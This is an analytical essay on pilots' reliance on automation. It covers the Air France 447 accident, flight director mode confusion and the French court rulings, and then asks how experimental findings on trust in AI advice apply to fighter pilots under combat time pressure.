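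The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and asked his colleague several times to descend. By 2:10:49 the pilot flying had lowered the nose to just over six degrees nose-up, but the aircraft was already above 37,000 feet and had lost about 50 knots in the climb.

At 2:10:51 the stall warning started again, this time for 54 seconds. The pilot flying applied full thrust and pulled back. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, then began to fall. When the captain came back at 2:11:42, the wings were meeting the air at more than 40 degrees and the aircraft was descending at about 10,000 feet per minute.

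Seconds after the captain returned to the cockpit, the stall warning stopped. The computers ignore the angle-of-attack sensors that trigger it when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, because the sensors need enough airflow to work. The designers wanted to prevent false alarms, but their rule also silenced the warning when the stall became extreme. About half a minute later, the pilot flying correctly pushed the nose down, and the warning returned. BEA linked two of the later warnings to nose-up inputs, so the warning did not always follow the correct action, although accounts of the accident often suggest that it did.

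The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28. Neither copilot had recognised the stall, according to BEA, and nor had the captain.

### The bars that came back

On this aircraft, the flight director needs at least two valid sources of air data. Without them, its bars vanish from the displays, but it stays switched on. If two sources agree again for about a second, the bars reappear and display instructions again without any action by the pilots. But the autopilot and autothrust stay off until a pilot presses a button to re-engage them.

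The pilots never switched the flight director off. Its bars came and went like this:

| Bars visible | Target of the vertical mode |
|---|---|
| Until 2:10:08 | Hold the cruising altitude |
| 2:10:17 to 2:10:21 | Return to the cruising altitude |
| 2:10:26 to 2:10:36 | Climb at 6,000 feet per minute |
| 2:10:42 to 2:10:43 | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute |
| 2:10:47 to 2:11:40 | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute |
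| 2:12:52 to 2:12:58 | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute |

They also appeared for about a second half a minute before impact.

When the flight director's bars return after a failure like this one, the flight director can engage in vertical speed mode, with the aircraft's rate of climb at that moment as its target. The targets of 6,000 and 1,400 feet per minute came from the pilot's own unintended climb, and nobody in the cockpit had chosen them. At 2:10:47, four seconds before the continuous stall warning, the bars came back with the target of 1,400 feet per minute. The aircraft was already slow, and to hold that climb as it slowed further, the pilot would have had to keep raising the nose.

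Under the manuals, pilots also had to either follow the flight director's bars or turn it off, and crews fly most of a flight with it on. Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed included turning it off. Air France had split that procedure into an emergency manoeuvre and a longer checklist. A crew that skipped the manoeuvre because the flight seemed safe would find no reminder in the checklist to turn the flight director off.

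The evidence that the pilot followed the bars depends on a reconstruction, because the recorder stored whether the bars were visible but not their position. BEA recalculated the position from other data, but for some periods it could only set limits, because nobody knows exactly when the right-hand probe was blocked. That probe was working again by 2:10:46 at the latest, so the reconstruction is more reliable for the bars' return at 2:10:47, which matters most.

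Even a perfect reconstruction would not show where the pilot was looking. AIN reported that the investigators associated the bars' appearances with nose-up inputs, but said only that he "might have followed" them. The timing supports this possibility, since the bars were visible for 49 of the 54 seconds of continuous stall warning and he kept making nose-up inputs. Following the bars would also explain why he agreed aloud to his colleague's requests to descend while still pulling the nose up.

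Other parts of the sequence fit this explanation less well. He was already raising the nose between 2:10:08 and 2:10:17, when there were no bars. Around the time the bars had their 6,000-foot target, he made several nose-down inputs, so he was not just tracking them, although their position is especially uncertain for that period. After 2:11:40 the bars were gone for more than a minute, during which he held a nose-up input for about 30 seconds, so he evidently didn't need them to pull back.

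The bars therefore cannot explain how the climb began or why he was still pulling near the end. They may well explain his inputs during the 53 seconds in between, when the aircraft went from slow flight into a deep stall. He probably followed them for at least some of that time, but this is inferred from timing and habit. The BEA recommended that regulators review the display logic so that the bars would either disappear or show appropriate orders in a stall.

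### Surprise, modes and a probable commission error

The autopilot's disconnection surprised the crew. *Time to Reflect* (Rosenkrans, 2012) quotes Sébastien David, who led BEA's human factors group, as saying that the crew was "very surprised" and that the group considered this normal in cruise. David also spoke of a "startle effect". Startle is a brief reflex, like the one a loud noise causes, whereas surprise can last until a person understands what is happening. The alarm may have startled the pilots for a few seconds, but their surprise lasted much longer. At 2:12:02 they were still telling each other that they had no valid displays.

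The accident may have involved two kinds of mode confusion, one of them about the flight control law. Pulling the stick back has different results under normal and alternate law, so a pilot who still relied on the normal protection would have misjudged what the aircraft would do. The monitoring pilot had named alternate law aloud, but David said investigators did not know how far the two men understood its consequences. He added that pilots almost never fly in anything but normal law during cruise.

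The flight director's modes are a stronger case of mode confusion. AIN reported that none of the pilots recognised the mode changes, because they were too busy. Before 2:10:08 the flight director's bars gave guidance for staying at 35,000 feet, but at 2:10:47 they gave guidance for continuing to climb. A pilot who assumed that the bars still led back to level flight would have had the wrong mode in mind, much as at Strasbourg, where the digits 33 could mean an angle or a rate of descent.

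If the pilot did follow the flight director bars, he also made a commission error, because he had plenty of evidence against them. The stall warning was sounding, and his colleague had told him to descend. About 15 seconds after the warning started, all three displayed speeds agreed at 185 knots, nearly 90 knots below the speed before the emergency. Although the flight director was calculating correctly for its mode, a nose-up order was wrong for an aircraft about to stall.

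The pilot may have relied too much on one automated cue and too little on another, the stall warning. BEA's human factors group cited research in which people under a heavy workload stopped noticing alarms, especially when the alarms conflicted with what they could see. The pilots also had other reasons to doubt the stall warning. The two earlier warnings had lasted about a second, during a sensor failure. Around the time the warning resumed, an arrow on the speed display probably showed the aircraft accelerating, an after-effect of the probe clearing. The pilots may also have mistaken the shaking and noise of the stall for signs of flying too fast, which airline pilots learn to fear.

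Complacency in the strict sense explains little of this. The first speed reading began to fall no more than about a second and a half before the autopilot disconnected, so d in the checking condition was close to zero. Even a pilot who checked the speed every few seconds would probably have learned of the failure from the alarm. The crew also noticed the disconnection, since the pilot flying took the controls at once. Years of flying on autopilot may have left the copilots with little practice at handling an airliner at 35,000 feet, but a pilot who monitored the autopilot perfectly would lose that skill too.

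The captain may have made an omission error after the stall warning stopped at 2:11:45. He had heard at most a few seconds of it in the cockpit. If he took the silence to mean that the aircraft was not stalled, he failed to respond to a problem because the automation had stopped announcing it. The recordings cannot confirm that he reasoned this way.

### The crews who kept control

BEA reviewed 13 other cases in which an A330 or the closely related A340 lost reliable speed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected in every case, and every crew kept control. Apart from some deliberate descents, no aircraft strayed more than about 1,000 feet from its altitude.

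BEA found no sign that any of those 13 crews had applied the procedure, which the AF 447 crew didn't apply either. Four of the crews did not recognise that their airspeed readings were unreliable. Nobody seems to have switched off the flight director, and its bars reappeared in all the cases BEA studied. Stall warnings sounded in nine of them. In a wider comparison of 17 events, the stall warning surprised many crews, who tended to regard it as inconsistent with their situation.

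The most obvious difference is that the other crews roughly kept their cruising pitch attitude or descended. A flight director that takes the current rate of climb as its target is fairly harmless if the aircraft is level, because the bars then guide the pilot to stay level. On AF 447 the bars came back during a climb, and they seem to have been dangerous mainly because they preserved an error the pilot had already made.

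A flight by the Brazilian airline TAM in November 2003 resembled the accident more closely. After at least two probes had iced up, both pilots pulled back, one of them as far as the stick would go, and the nose rose to 13 degrees. But when the stall warning sounded, the crew pushed the nose down hard. The aircraft stayed within 600 feet of its altitude, although the occupants went from nearly twice their normal weight to slightly less than weightless over four minutes. The AF 447 crew was therefore not the only one to pull up, and a crew that believed the stall warning could recover.

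These cases do not give a reliable accident rate, because BEA left out several known events for lack of information and crews may not have reported others. They do show that losing airspeed readings and the flight director bars reappearing are not enough to cause a crash, and that the AF 447 crew was not unusual in failing to use the procedure.

### Emergencies without an appointment

Both copilots had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator, but the training helped them little. The pilot flying had done the exercise on 2 February 2009, four months before the accident, and his colleague had done it in December 2008.

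Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested one possible answer in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*. In a simulator, they gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that airlines must cover in regular training: a stall, an engine failure on take-off, and wind shear, a sudden change in the wind that can push a low-flying aircraft towards the ground. Each pilot faced the emergencies both in the form familiar from training and in less predictable circumstances.

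The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when the emergencies came in the familiar form, but their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. They evidently knew the techniques, but they had less practice in recognising the problem and choosing a technique, because in training they usually knew from the timetable which emergency to expect and which technique to use.

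This fits AF 447 well. The monitoring pilot said what the problem was, but neither man went on to use the procedure that both had practised. The study is small, however, and did not reproduce a loss of speed readings at high altitude. It could also understate the effect, since pilots in a simulator experiment expect something to go wrong, unlike pilots on a night flight over the Atlantic.

The same result raises a doubt about teaching pilots to resist bad automated advice. A pilot who has learned to reject faulty cues in a lesson about them may not reject one on a routine flight. Trainers would need to introduce faults when pilots don't expect them.

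### The dispute over cause

The case against the pilots rests partly on BEA's simulation of the first 54 seconds. Without any inputs from the pilot flying, the simulated aircraft gradually rolled, but its pitch and altitude changed little. His inputs therefore caused the climb. Jean-Paul Troadec, then BEA's director, told investigators at a 2012 conference that the accident came "above all" from the crew's loss of situation awareness, their grasp of what the aircraft was doing.

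Critics of the design can accept all of this and still argue that the aircraft made recovery too difficult. The fault display listed systems that had stopped working but didn't identify the blocked probes as the cause. The stall warning stopped during the worst part of the stall, and the flight director bars showed the opposite of what the pilot needed to do. Those who blame training can point out that neither the manufacturer nor the airline had properly prepared crews for a failure both knew about.

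These explanations are compatible, but the evidence for them is not equally strong. The simulation directly tested what would have happened without the pilot's inputs. The BEA did not report testing crews on the same failure with and without the flight director bars, so nobody knows whether this pilot would have recovered if the bars had stayed off.

The French courts have disagreed too. Investigating judges dismissed the case against Airbus and Air France in 2019, but an appeal chamber sent it to trial. In April 2023 the trial court acquitted both companies, finding some imprudence but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash (Claims Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash*, 2026). On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeal court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000, according to its summary (Cour d'appel de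 Paris, 2026).

The court listed the companies' faults in *Les fautes retenues* (2026). Airbus had underestimated how serious the probe failures were and had been slow to warn airlines. It had not provided a message explaining the failure, and it introduced its new stall recovery procedure only after the accident. Air France had trained its pilots inadequately and made too little use of reports from its own crews, who had met the same icing problem in 2008 and 2009. The court held that each fault had contributed to the deaths in an "indirect but certain" way. Both courts found fault with the companies, but they differed over whether those faults had caused the crash.

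The list supports a weaker reading than the one in Claims Journal, which reported that the court had held the companies "solely culpable". The judges rejected the defence that only the pilots' errors had caused the accident, which is different from finding that the pilots made no errors. The list does not include the flight director, so the conviction adds nothing to the evidence that its bars misled the pilot.

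The French airline pilots' union welcomed the ruling and said it would be "unacceptable" to blame the pilots alone (Newsday, 2026). Both companies said they would appeal to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for such cases. Airbus (2026) objected that the conviction went against both the public prosecutor's submissions and the 2019 dismissal. As of early December 2026, there were no reports of a ruling on the appeals.

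### From one airliner to a fighter

AF 447 shows that qualified pilots can hold an aircraft in a stall through almost a minute of continuous warning, with correct speeds on their displays for much of that time. It also shows that a flight director can respond to a pilot's mistake by instructing the pilot to continue it. A single accident can't show how often either would happen to fighter pilots, which has to be estimated from experiments and incident records.

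The crew's failure to recognise the stall is probably the part of the accident that applies least to fighter pilots, who regularly manoeuvre close to the limits of lift and know from training how it feels. An airline pilot may go a whole career without stalling an airliner outside a simulator. But AF 447 had a second pilot, who noticed the climb and said so. A pilot alone in a fighter would have had to notice it unaided.

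The problem of guidance returning after an interruption could transfer more directly to an AI assistant, because it depends on the system's design. Suppose a combat assistant is recommending a heading when jamming cuts off its data. The pilot turns hard to avoid a missile, and when the data return twenty seconds later, the assistant treats the new heading as the one the pilot wants. Its recommendation looks the same as before but now leads away from the formation, and the pilot may follow it because the guidance was sound before the interruption.

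Designers could require the pilot to accept the guidance again after a dropout, as A330 pilots had to do with the autopilot. That would take a second or two at a bad moment, and a pilot who got used to the request might accept it without reading it. Alternatively, the assistant could resume by itself but announce its new target, for example "guidance back, holding present heading". An air force could compare the two designs in a simulator by interrupting the assistant without warning, restoring it with the wrong target, and counting how many pilots follow that target.

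## Whether airline findings hold for military users

The airline experiments have no close counterpart among fighter pilots, so anyone who cites them as a warning about combat AI assistants is extrapolating. The extrapolation needs four premises:

1. The airline finding comes from a psychological mechanism, and not from a peculiarity of airliners or of the experiment.
2. The mechanism operates in fighter pilots.
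3. The conditions that trigger it are present in a fighter.
4. Nothing about combat blocks the mechanism or reverses its effect.

Time pressure, danger and deception are the main factors that determine whether combat blocks or reverses the effects found in airline cockpits, and they need to be examined separately. In peacetime, researchers can test the other assumptions behind applying airline findings to military users.

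The philosopher Daniel Steel, in a 2008 book on extrapolation, described how arguments of this kind can become circular. To know that a finding about one group holds for another, we have to know that the groups are alike in the ways that matter. But if we knew that much about the second group, we would hardly need to study the first. Steel's solution is to compare only the steps of the mechanism at which the groups are likely to differ. For complacency, the steps are roughly that the automation works for a long time, the person's attention moves to other tasks, and a failure then goes unseen. The last step is not in doubt, since a fighter pilot who isn't looking at a display can't see that it is wrong. The first two are in doubt, because the assistant may not work steadily for long enough, and the pilot's attention may not move even if it does.

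Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie argued in 2012 that a cause usually works only in combination with other factors, which may be missing elsewhere. They give the example of a nutrition project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that taught mothers how to feed their children and seemed to work well. A similar project in Bangladesh achieved little, partly because mothers-in-law and husbands often controlled the family's food, even though the mothers there presumably learned just as well. In the same way, fighter pilots could think exactly as airline pilots do and still not make the same errors.

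The evidence about causes is better for some errors than for others. The complacency effect disappeared when people had nothing else to do, as would be expected if divided attention causes it. People can make commission errors because they don't look at the contrary evidence or because they discount it, and a new cockpit could affect one cause without affecting the other. Mode confusion depends least on psychology, because a pilot of any aircraft who doesn't know a system's rule will mispredict what it does.

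### Where fighter pilots might differ

Air forces select people who can do several things at once, then train them for years to do so under pressure. This probably makes some difference. But airlines also select and train their pilots, and almost all of those in the engine-fire study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues shut down an engine because of a false warning. Fighter pilots' greater capacity for work may also only postpone the problem, because designers will be tempted to give them more tasks, such as directing uncrewed wingmen.

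Having no second pilot probably hurts the detection of silent failures less than one might expect. Student pairs working with a computer aid missed as many events as students working alone, so a second pilot may not add much vigilance. A colleague is more useful once something has visibly gone wrong, as on AF 447, where the monitoring pilot noticed the climb. Lone pilots might do more checking themselves because they have no colleague to leave it to, but they also have more to do and can still leave it to the assistant.

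Exposure is harder to judge, because an airliner's autopilot works for most of every flight and a combat assistant may give only a few prompts per sortie. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how trust develops with exposure. The study drew on about 200 hours of tests, between 2021 and 2023, of a two-seat light aeroplane that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. Two test pilots and three engineers reviewed the cockpit videos and flight data and estimated how much they had trusted the system at each moment. In cruise, where the system flew more smoothly and precisely than the test pilot, their trust rose slowly and then levelled off. During take-off and landing, they demanded more of the system before they would leave it in control, and the test pilot kept a hand over the disengage switch.

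The hand guarding the switch is better evidence than the estimates, which five people made afterwards. Most of the paper's authors also work for Ribbit, the company that makes the system. Still, a pilot who guards the switch on take-off and relaxes in cruise is behaving roughly as the checking condition implies, because L, the loss from a missed failure, is greater near the ground. Many hours of good performance by the system had not removed that habit, at least in test pilots, whose job is to expect faults.

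The remaining objection is that an airliner's autopilot follows written rules, while a combat assistant may have learned its behaviour from data. This should have little effect on whether pilots become complacent, because a run of correct picture calls feels the same to them whatever produced it. But it may make complacency more dangerous. A learned system can meet a situation unlike its training data, and p, the probability of failure, then jumps without any outward sign. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) adds that current AI errors are often plausible but false outputs rather than obvious failures. A plausible error lowers d, the chance that a check catches it. Both changes make the assistant's good record a worse guide to its next answer than an autopilot's would be.

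### Bad advice in an F-16 simulator

*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) describes the experiment that comes closest to a fighter pilot taking AI advice. Scielzo and Lin work for CAE USA, part of a company that sells simulators and military training, and CAE paid for the study. They recruited 14 military pilots, who averaged about 1,600 flying hours, and 14 people with almost no flying experience.

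Each participant sat in an F-16 simulator and used a tablet to direct four uncrewed wingmen on missions against enemy air defences. Every mission contained five tracks, each either a real target or a decoy. The system combined the wingmen's sensor data into a confidence score between 0 and 100 for each track, and participants were told to treat a score above 80 as a recommendation to attack. They could open each wingman's data separately to check the score. After each decision, the tablet showed whether they had been right.

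The missions lasted up to 15 minutes, and each participant flew all four, in varying order:

| Mission | Recommendations | Extra task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three bad, then two good | Avoid fishing boats that turn hostile |
| 2 | Five good | Avoid fishing boats that turn hostile |
| 3 | Three good, then two bad | None |
| 4 | Five bad | None |

(The paper's own table has a different version, in which mission 3 was bad throughout and mission 4 began with two good recommendations. The results make sense only if mission 3 was the one that began well, as the paper's text has it.)

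Participants' trust, which they rated from 1 to 5 during the missions, averaged 3.82 in missions 2 and 3 and 2.37 in missions 1 and 4. They also identified tracks more accurately and followed the recommendations more often in missions 2 and 3. Wrong advice therefore led to wrong identifications, although participants evidently recognized some of it as wrong. The experiment had no group that worked unaided, so it can't show whether bad advice was worse than none.

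Scielzo and Lin counted mission 3 as good advice despite its bad ending, and mission 1 as bad advice despite its good ending, because trust seemed to depend on how a mission began. The trust figures are therefore not exact averages for good and bad advice. Trust was significantly higher in mission 3 than in mission 1, although the two contained almost the same number of good recommendations. If trust had depended only on the system's accuracy, it would have averaged about the same in both. The hostile boats in mission 1 probably don't explain the difference, because mission 2 also had them and trust there was high.

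If early accuracy anchors trust, a pilot whose assistant starts a sortie well may keep trusting it after it starts to fail. Mission 3 could have shown whether this affects behaviour, specifically whether participants checked the last two tracks less carefully, and got them wrong more often, than people whose mission had started badly. Scielzo and Lin averaged accuracy over whole missions, so their results don't isolate late failures after early success, which would be the closest test of complacency. They also don't report how often participants opened the separate sensor data, which is a direct measure of checking.

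The F-16 simulator also gave participants prompt feedback on their mistakes. A pilot who destroys a decoy from long range may not learn of the error until after landing, if at all. In the naval study by Foroughi and colleagues, people's trust in the automation rose when they missed its failures, so the anchoring could be stronger in practice.

Most of the results combine the pilots with the novices. In one of the few separate comparisons, the pilots described themselves as more inclined to trust technology, averaging 3.96 out of 5, compared with 3.58 for the novices. This is weak evidence against the idea that military flying makes people sceptical of machines. But the pilots were about 17 years older, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their careers.

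### Trust and behaviour

Military researchers often ask pilots how much they trust a system. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested whether the answers predict what pilots do. They gave 17 US Army aviators four tasks at once, including tracking a target and monitoring a system, much as in the original complacency experiment. The aviators could hand any task to automation, either on their own initiative or when prompted because their performance had slipped. The automation was 70 per cent reliable in some trials and 90 per cent in others.

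Neither the aviators' general inclination to trust technology nor their ratings after each trial predicted how much they used the automation. Their workload was a better predictor, since they accepted more prompts when it was high. Using the automation improved their scores but did not make the work feel easier.

With only 17 people, the study could have missed a moderate link between trust and use. Each trial also lasted only five minutes, whereas complacency appeared in the laboratory after about 20. The result is still a reason not to treat trust ratings as a measure of reliance. In Scielzo and Lin's own data, too, the ratings that participants entered during the missions did not significantly predict either their accuracy or how often they followed the advice. A questionnaire after each mission did correlate with both, but by then participants had seen how well they had done.

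A University of Iowa study, *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (2022), recorded behaviour in real flight. Nine evaluation pilots from the US Air Force Test Pilot School took part in nine dogfight scenarios, monitoring an autonomous agent that controlled their aircraft while they worked on a mission-management task. The researchers tracked how often the pilots cross-checked the agent and when they disengaged it, and estimated their mental workload throughout the flight. These measures agreed well enough with questionnaires to serve as possible indicators of trust.

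This is the kind of evidence Steel's approach calls for, because it concerns the doubtful step, where a pilot's attention goes while the automation flies. But the researchers left for later work the question of whether the pilots trusted the agent too much, too little or about the right amount. Answering it requires an estimate of how often the pilots should have looked, which depends on how likely the agent was to fail and how much harm a missed failure would have done.

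Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tried to improve how pilots divide their attention. Participants worked on combat tasks during live aerial manoeuvres while simulated autonomous agents appeared to control the aircraft. With an attention calibration system, they performed better, reported less workload and trusted the autonomy more.

The gain in performance is encouraging, because a system that helps pilots look at the right moment would lower c, the effort a check takes. The rise in trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the autonomy too little before, so a count of the failures they caught would be a better test. DARPA, the US military's research agency, partly funded the work through its programme to develop autonomous dogfighting, which depends on pilots trusting such agents.

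### Thirteen pilots and a straggling wingman

In earlier laboratory experiments, people trusted the reliable parts of a system less when another part was unreliable. Researchers call this the pull-down or contagion effect. Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues looked for it in 13 experienced fighter pilots, some of them retired, and did not find it.

*The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, by Mator and Piper, describes an experiment in which each pilot supervised four uncrewed wingmen through six scenarios in a cockpit simulator. In four scenarios, one wingman lagged behind the formation and then corrected itself. The pilot had 20 seconds to report the error before an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. At the end of each scenario, the pilot chose one wingman to strike an important ground target.

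*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) reports that the faulty wingman did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the other three, but supervising it took more mental effort. Lyons told Dolan that the sample was small and that other researchers needed to replicate the result.

The finding supports the view that experienced pilots judge automation more carefully than students do, but it has little bearing on complacency, which concerns errors that pilots haven't noticed. The experiment shows how pilots respond to an error they know about, because fighter pilots routinely fly in formation and can recognize a straggler, and the battle manager soon told those who missed it.

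It is also debatable whether the pilots were right to judge each wingman on its own record. This makes sense for a bent wing or a worn engine, but less sense for a software fault. If four wingmen run the same software, a fault in one is a reason to trust the other three less. The experimenters gave some of the wingmen a different name and suggested that their capabilities differed, but this made no significant difference to the pilots' trust.

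### Cadets, civilians and wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues measured commission errors directly, though not in pilots. In May 2025, they gave an online test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, drawn from an earlier survey in nine countries.

Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, based on the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They then received advice from a source described as either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was wrong about half the time. For the main analysis, Kahn and colleagues used the easier trials, in which participants could have confirmed the right answer by looking at the picture. Anyone who switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice therefore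 made a commission error.

Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. These percentages seem low partly because they include trials in which the algorithm was right. When a statistical model is limited to trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and sex, the estimates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. In both comparisons, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians.

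Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' military education, which includes training in AI, may explain the difference. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. In practice, they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians and about 50 per cent expected from guessing. People who can barely tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice. The statistical model also adjusts for practice scores, but five practice trials measure skill only crudely. The surveys were also three years apart, and public experience of AI grew quickly in that time.

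If skill explains the result, it is still encouraging for fighter pilots, who are better than almost anyone at reading a tactical display. But their protection would last only as long as the skill does, and it wouldn't extend to judgements that the assistant can make and the pilot can't.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and they treat this as algorithm aversion. The cadet figure is poor evidence of aversion because it seems to count some agreement with the algorithm as rejection. "Following" the advice meant switching to it, so a cadet who kept an answer that the algorithm had just confirmed would count as having rejected its advice. The algorithm would have agreed with the cadet's first answer in about half of the trials, and these seem not to have been excluded. The cadets completed 1,180 of the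 easier trials (236 × 5), of which about four in nine, or 524, came with advice from the algorithm, and the analysis covers 516.

The cadets were about as likely to change their answers for a human analyst as for an algorithm. They changed them nearly twice as often when they read that the source had been extensively tested as when they read that it was still being tested. Giving more weight to a tested source is sensible, and the results show no sign of special deference to machines. The survey could not measure omission errors, because participants always answered before receiving any advice.

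### Preferring the human analyst

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a paper in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, provides stronger evidence of aversion. It reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system that helps officers choose targets, and asked participants whether to approve strikes.

In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. The difference was largest when the strike was likely to cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information eliminated the difference. The paper's abstract, which Schneier on Security reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026), is slightly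 more cautious, stating that explanations reduced the aversion to AI. Shereshevsky found no evidence of automation bias and complained that writers on law and ethics often assume it without evidence.

The sample is far larger than in any of the pilot studies, and its members serve in a military that uses such systems. The experiments show a preference for human sources, but the lower approval rate with AI information is an error only if the real system is as accurate as the officers. People who hesitate to kill civilians based on information from an unfamiliar machine may simply be cautious.

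An explanation that makes people accept more recommendations helps when the recommendations are sound but does harm when they are bad, as may have happened with the more transparent version of the manoeuvre aid. An air force that adds explanations to overcome aversion should check that its pilots can still recognise bad advice.

A reader of Schneier on Security wondered whether people behave differently when researchers are watching, and cited press reports that Israeli operators had approved targets in Gaza in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting was probably wrong, and attribute the system's use to the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. Neither side has data on how often operators approved bad recommendations in the field, so the reports don't show whether the experiments reflect what happens in war.

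Approving a strike from a desk also differs from taking advice in a cockpit. The participants faced no personal risk whatever they decided, but a fighter pilot who rejects a correct warning may die.

### Automation that pilots already fly with

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System is an example from outside the laboratory. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes control, levels the wings, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and returns control to the pilot. Earlier systems only gave a warning, which doesn't help a pilot who has lost consciousness in a hard turn. Pilots can switch the automatic system off, so its value depends on whether they trust it enough to leave it on.

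Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots who knew the system well. The pilots cared most that it did not interfere when they had the situation under control. To avoid such interference, the developers had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Pilots would regard an intervention before that moment as a nuisance, so the system had to act between then and the last moment at which the aircraft could still clear the ground. This interval was the "nuisance budget".

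The test pilots also valued the system's reliability, which they had seen in flight tests, and its pull-up, which matched what they would have done themselves. Two arrowheads on the head-up display move toward each other as the ground gets closer, so the pilot can see an intervention coming.

Lyons and colleagues worried that pilots who trusted the system too much would fly more aggressively, perhaps using the arrowheads to judge how low they could go. The danger is real but easy to exaggerate. The developers designed the system to prevent up to 98 per cent of past accidents of this kind. At that rate, one dangerous approach in 50 would still end in a crash, so pilots would have to get into trouble more than 50 times as often before they crashed more than they did without the system. For an assistant that catches 80 per cent of threats, a fivefold increase in dangerous situations would cancel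 the benefit.

The case is a limited guide to AI advice because the system gives no instruction that a pilot could wrongly follow, and it acts too late for anyone to check its decision first. The interviews record test pilots' opinions of the system, which are weak evidence of how squadron pilots fly with it.

Because the pilots disliked false alarms, designers who want them to keep a combat assistant switched on will be tempted to make it alert them only when its confidence is fairly high. It will then raise fewer false alarms but miss more threats. The naval study found that misses are harder to notice than false alarms, so a design that pilots like could leave them with more errors that they fail to catch.

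### The experiment still missing

Together, the studies support the claim that some of the airline mechanisms operate in military users. Wrong advice makes them identify targets less accurately, good early performance by the automation keeps their trust high, and a heavy workload makes them accept more help from it. They do not always trust automation, however. Cadets followed only a small share of wrong advice, and Israeli personnel preferred human sources. None of the studies tested whether fighter pilots overlook a silent failure after a long run of good performance, and none tested for mode confusion. Expecting the airline findings to hold for those errors still depends on airline and laboratory evidence.

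Sponsorship may help explain the gap. Air forces, DARPA and manufacturers want to know whether pilots will accept new equipment, so their researchers tend to measure trust. Even an honest study of acceptance can have little bearing on whether pilots miss failures. In simulators and surveys, participants expect something to go wrong and nobody dies if they overlook it, so they may check more than they would on a routine sortie or take less care than they would in combat. It's hard to know which effect is larger.

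A direct test would give fighter pilots an assistant that worked correctly for an hour or more, then silently missed a threat visible on their own radar. Some pilots would have trained with an assistant that failed at irregular intervals, and others with one that never failed. Suppose 34 per cent of the pilots trained with a faultless assistant noticed the miss, as in the naval study, and irregular failures in training raised this to 60 per cent. Researchers would then need about 54 pilots in each group, or 108 in all, for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference with one failure per pilot. The F-16 simulator, live-flight and wingman studies of 2022 to 2025 had 36 pilots in total.

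## How combat tempo changes reliance on advice

Suppose two opposing fighters are 40 nautical miles apart and closing at 1,200 knots, or 20 miles a minute. If one of the pilots must decide what to do before the gap shrinks to 25 miles, that pilot has 45 seconds. The pilot's AI assistant has labelled five tracks as hostile, and checking each label against the radar and infrared pictures takes 12 seconds. Checking three labels would leave nine seconds to choose a target. Checking all five would take a minute, 15 seconds longer than the pilot has.

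If one label in 20 is false and a check catches six in ten false labels, five unchecked labels include 0.25 false ones on average. Checking three of the five reduces the average number of undetected false labels to 0.16, and checking all five would reduce it to 0.10. The last two checks therefore help, but the pilot has to give up something different to make them than to make the first three.

Time pressure raises c in the checking condition, p × d × L > c. On a quiet patrol, c is a few seconds of attention. For the fourth and fifth checks, it also includes the harm from deciding late. Suppose the delay raises the chance of being shot down by q, and the pilot counts firing at a decoy as a harm of 1 and being shot down as a harm of 50. A check then prevents an expected harm of 0.03, as in the earlier decoy example, and adds an expected harm of 50 × q, so it is worthwhile only if q is below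 0.0006. A 12-second delay at that range could easily add more risk than that, so the pilot would be right to act on the label without checking it.

The answer changes if the aircraft with the false label might be friendly. A pilot who thinks killing a colleague is as bad as being shot down should accept a rise in risk of up to 3 per cent to make the same check. The pilot should therefore use the three available checks on the tracks most likely to be friendly, and may have to hold fire on any others that could be friendly.

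Pilots also have some control over tempo. Turning partly away might halve the closing speed to 600 knots. The same 15 miles would then take 90 seconds, enough for seven checks, but the turn might give the opponent the first shot.

### An instruction nobody had time to check

Suppose the fourth track is a decoy that the infrared picture would expose, and the pilot fires without checking the picture because the 45 seconds have run out. This is a commission error only if the evidence was available, which is debatable. The picture was on a screen in front of the pilot, but reading it would have taken 12 seconds that the pilot did not have.

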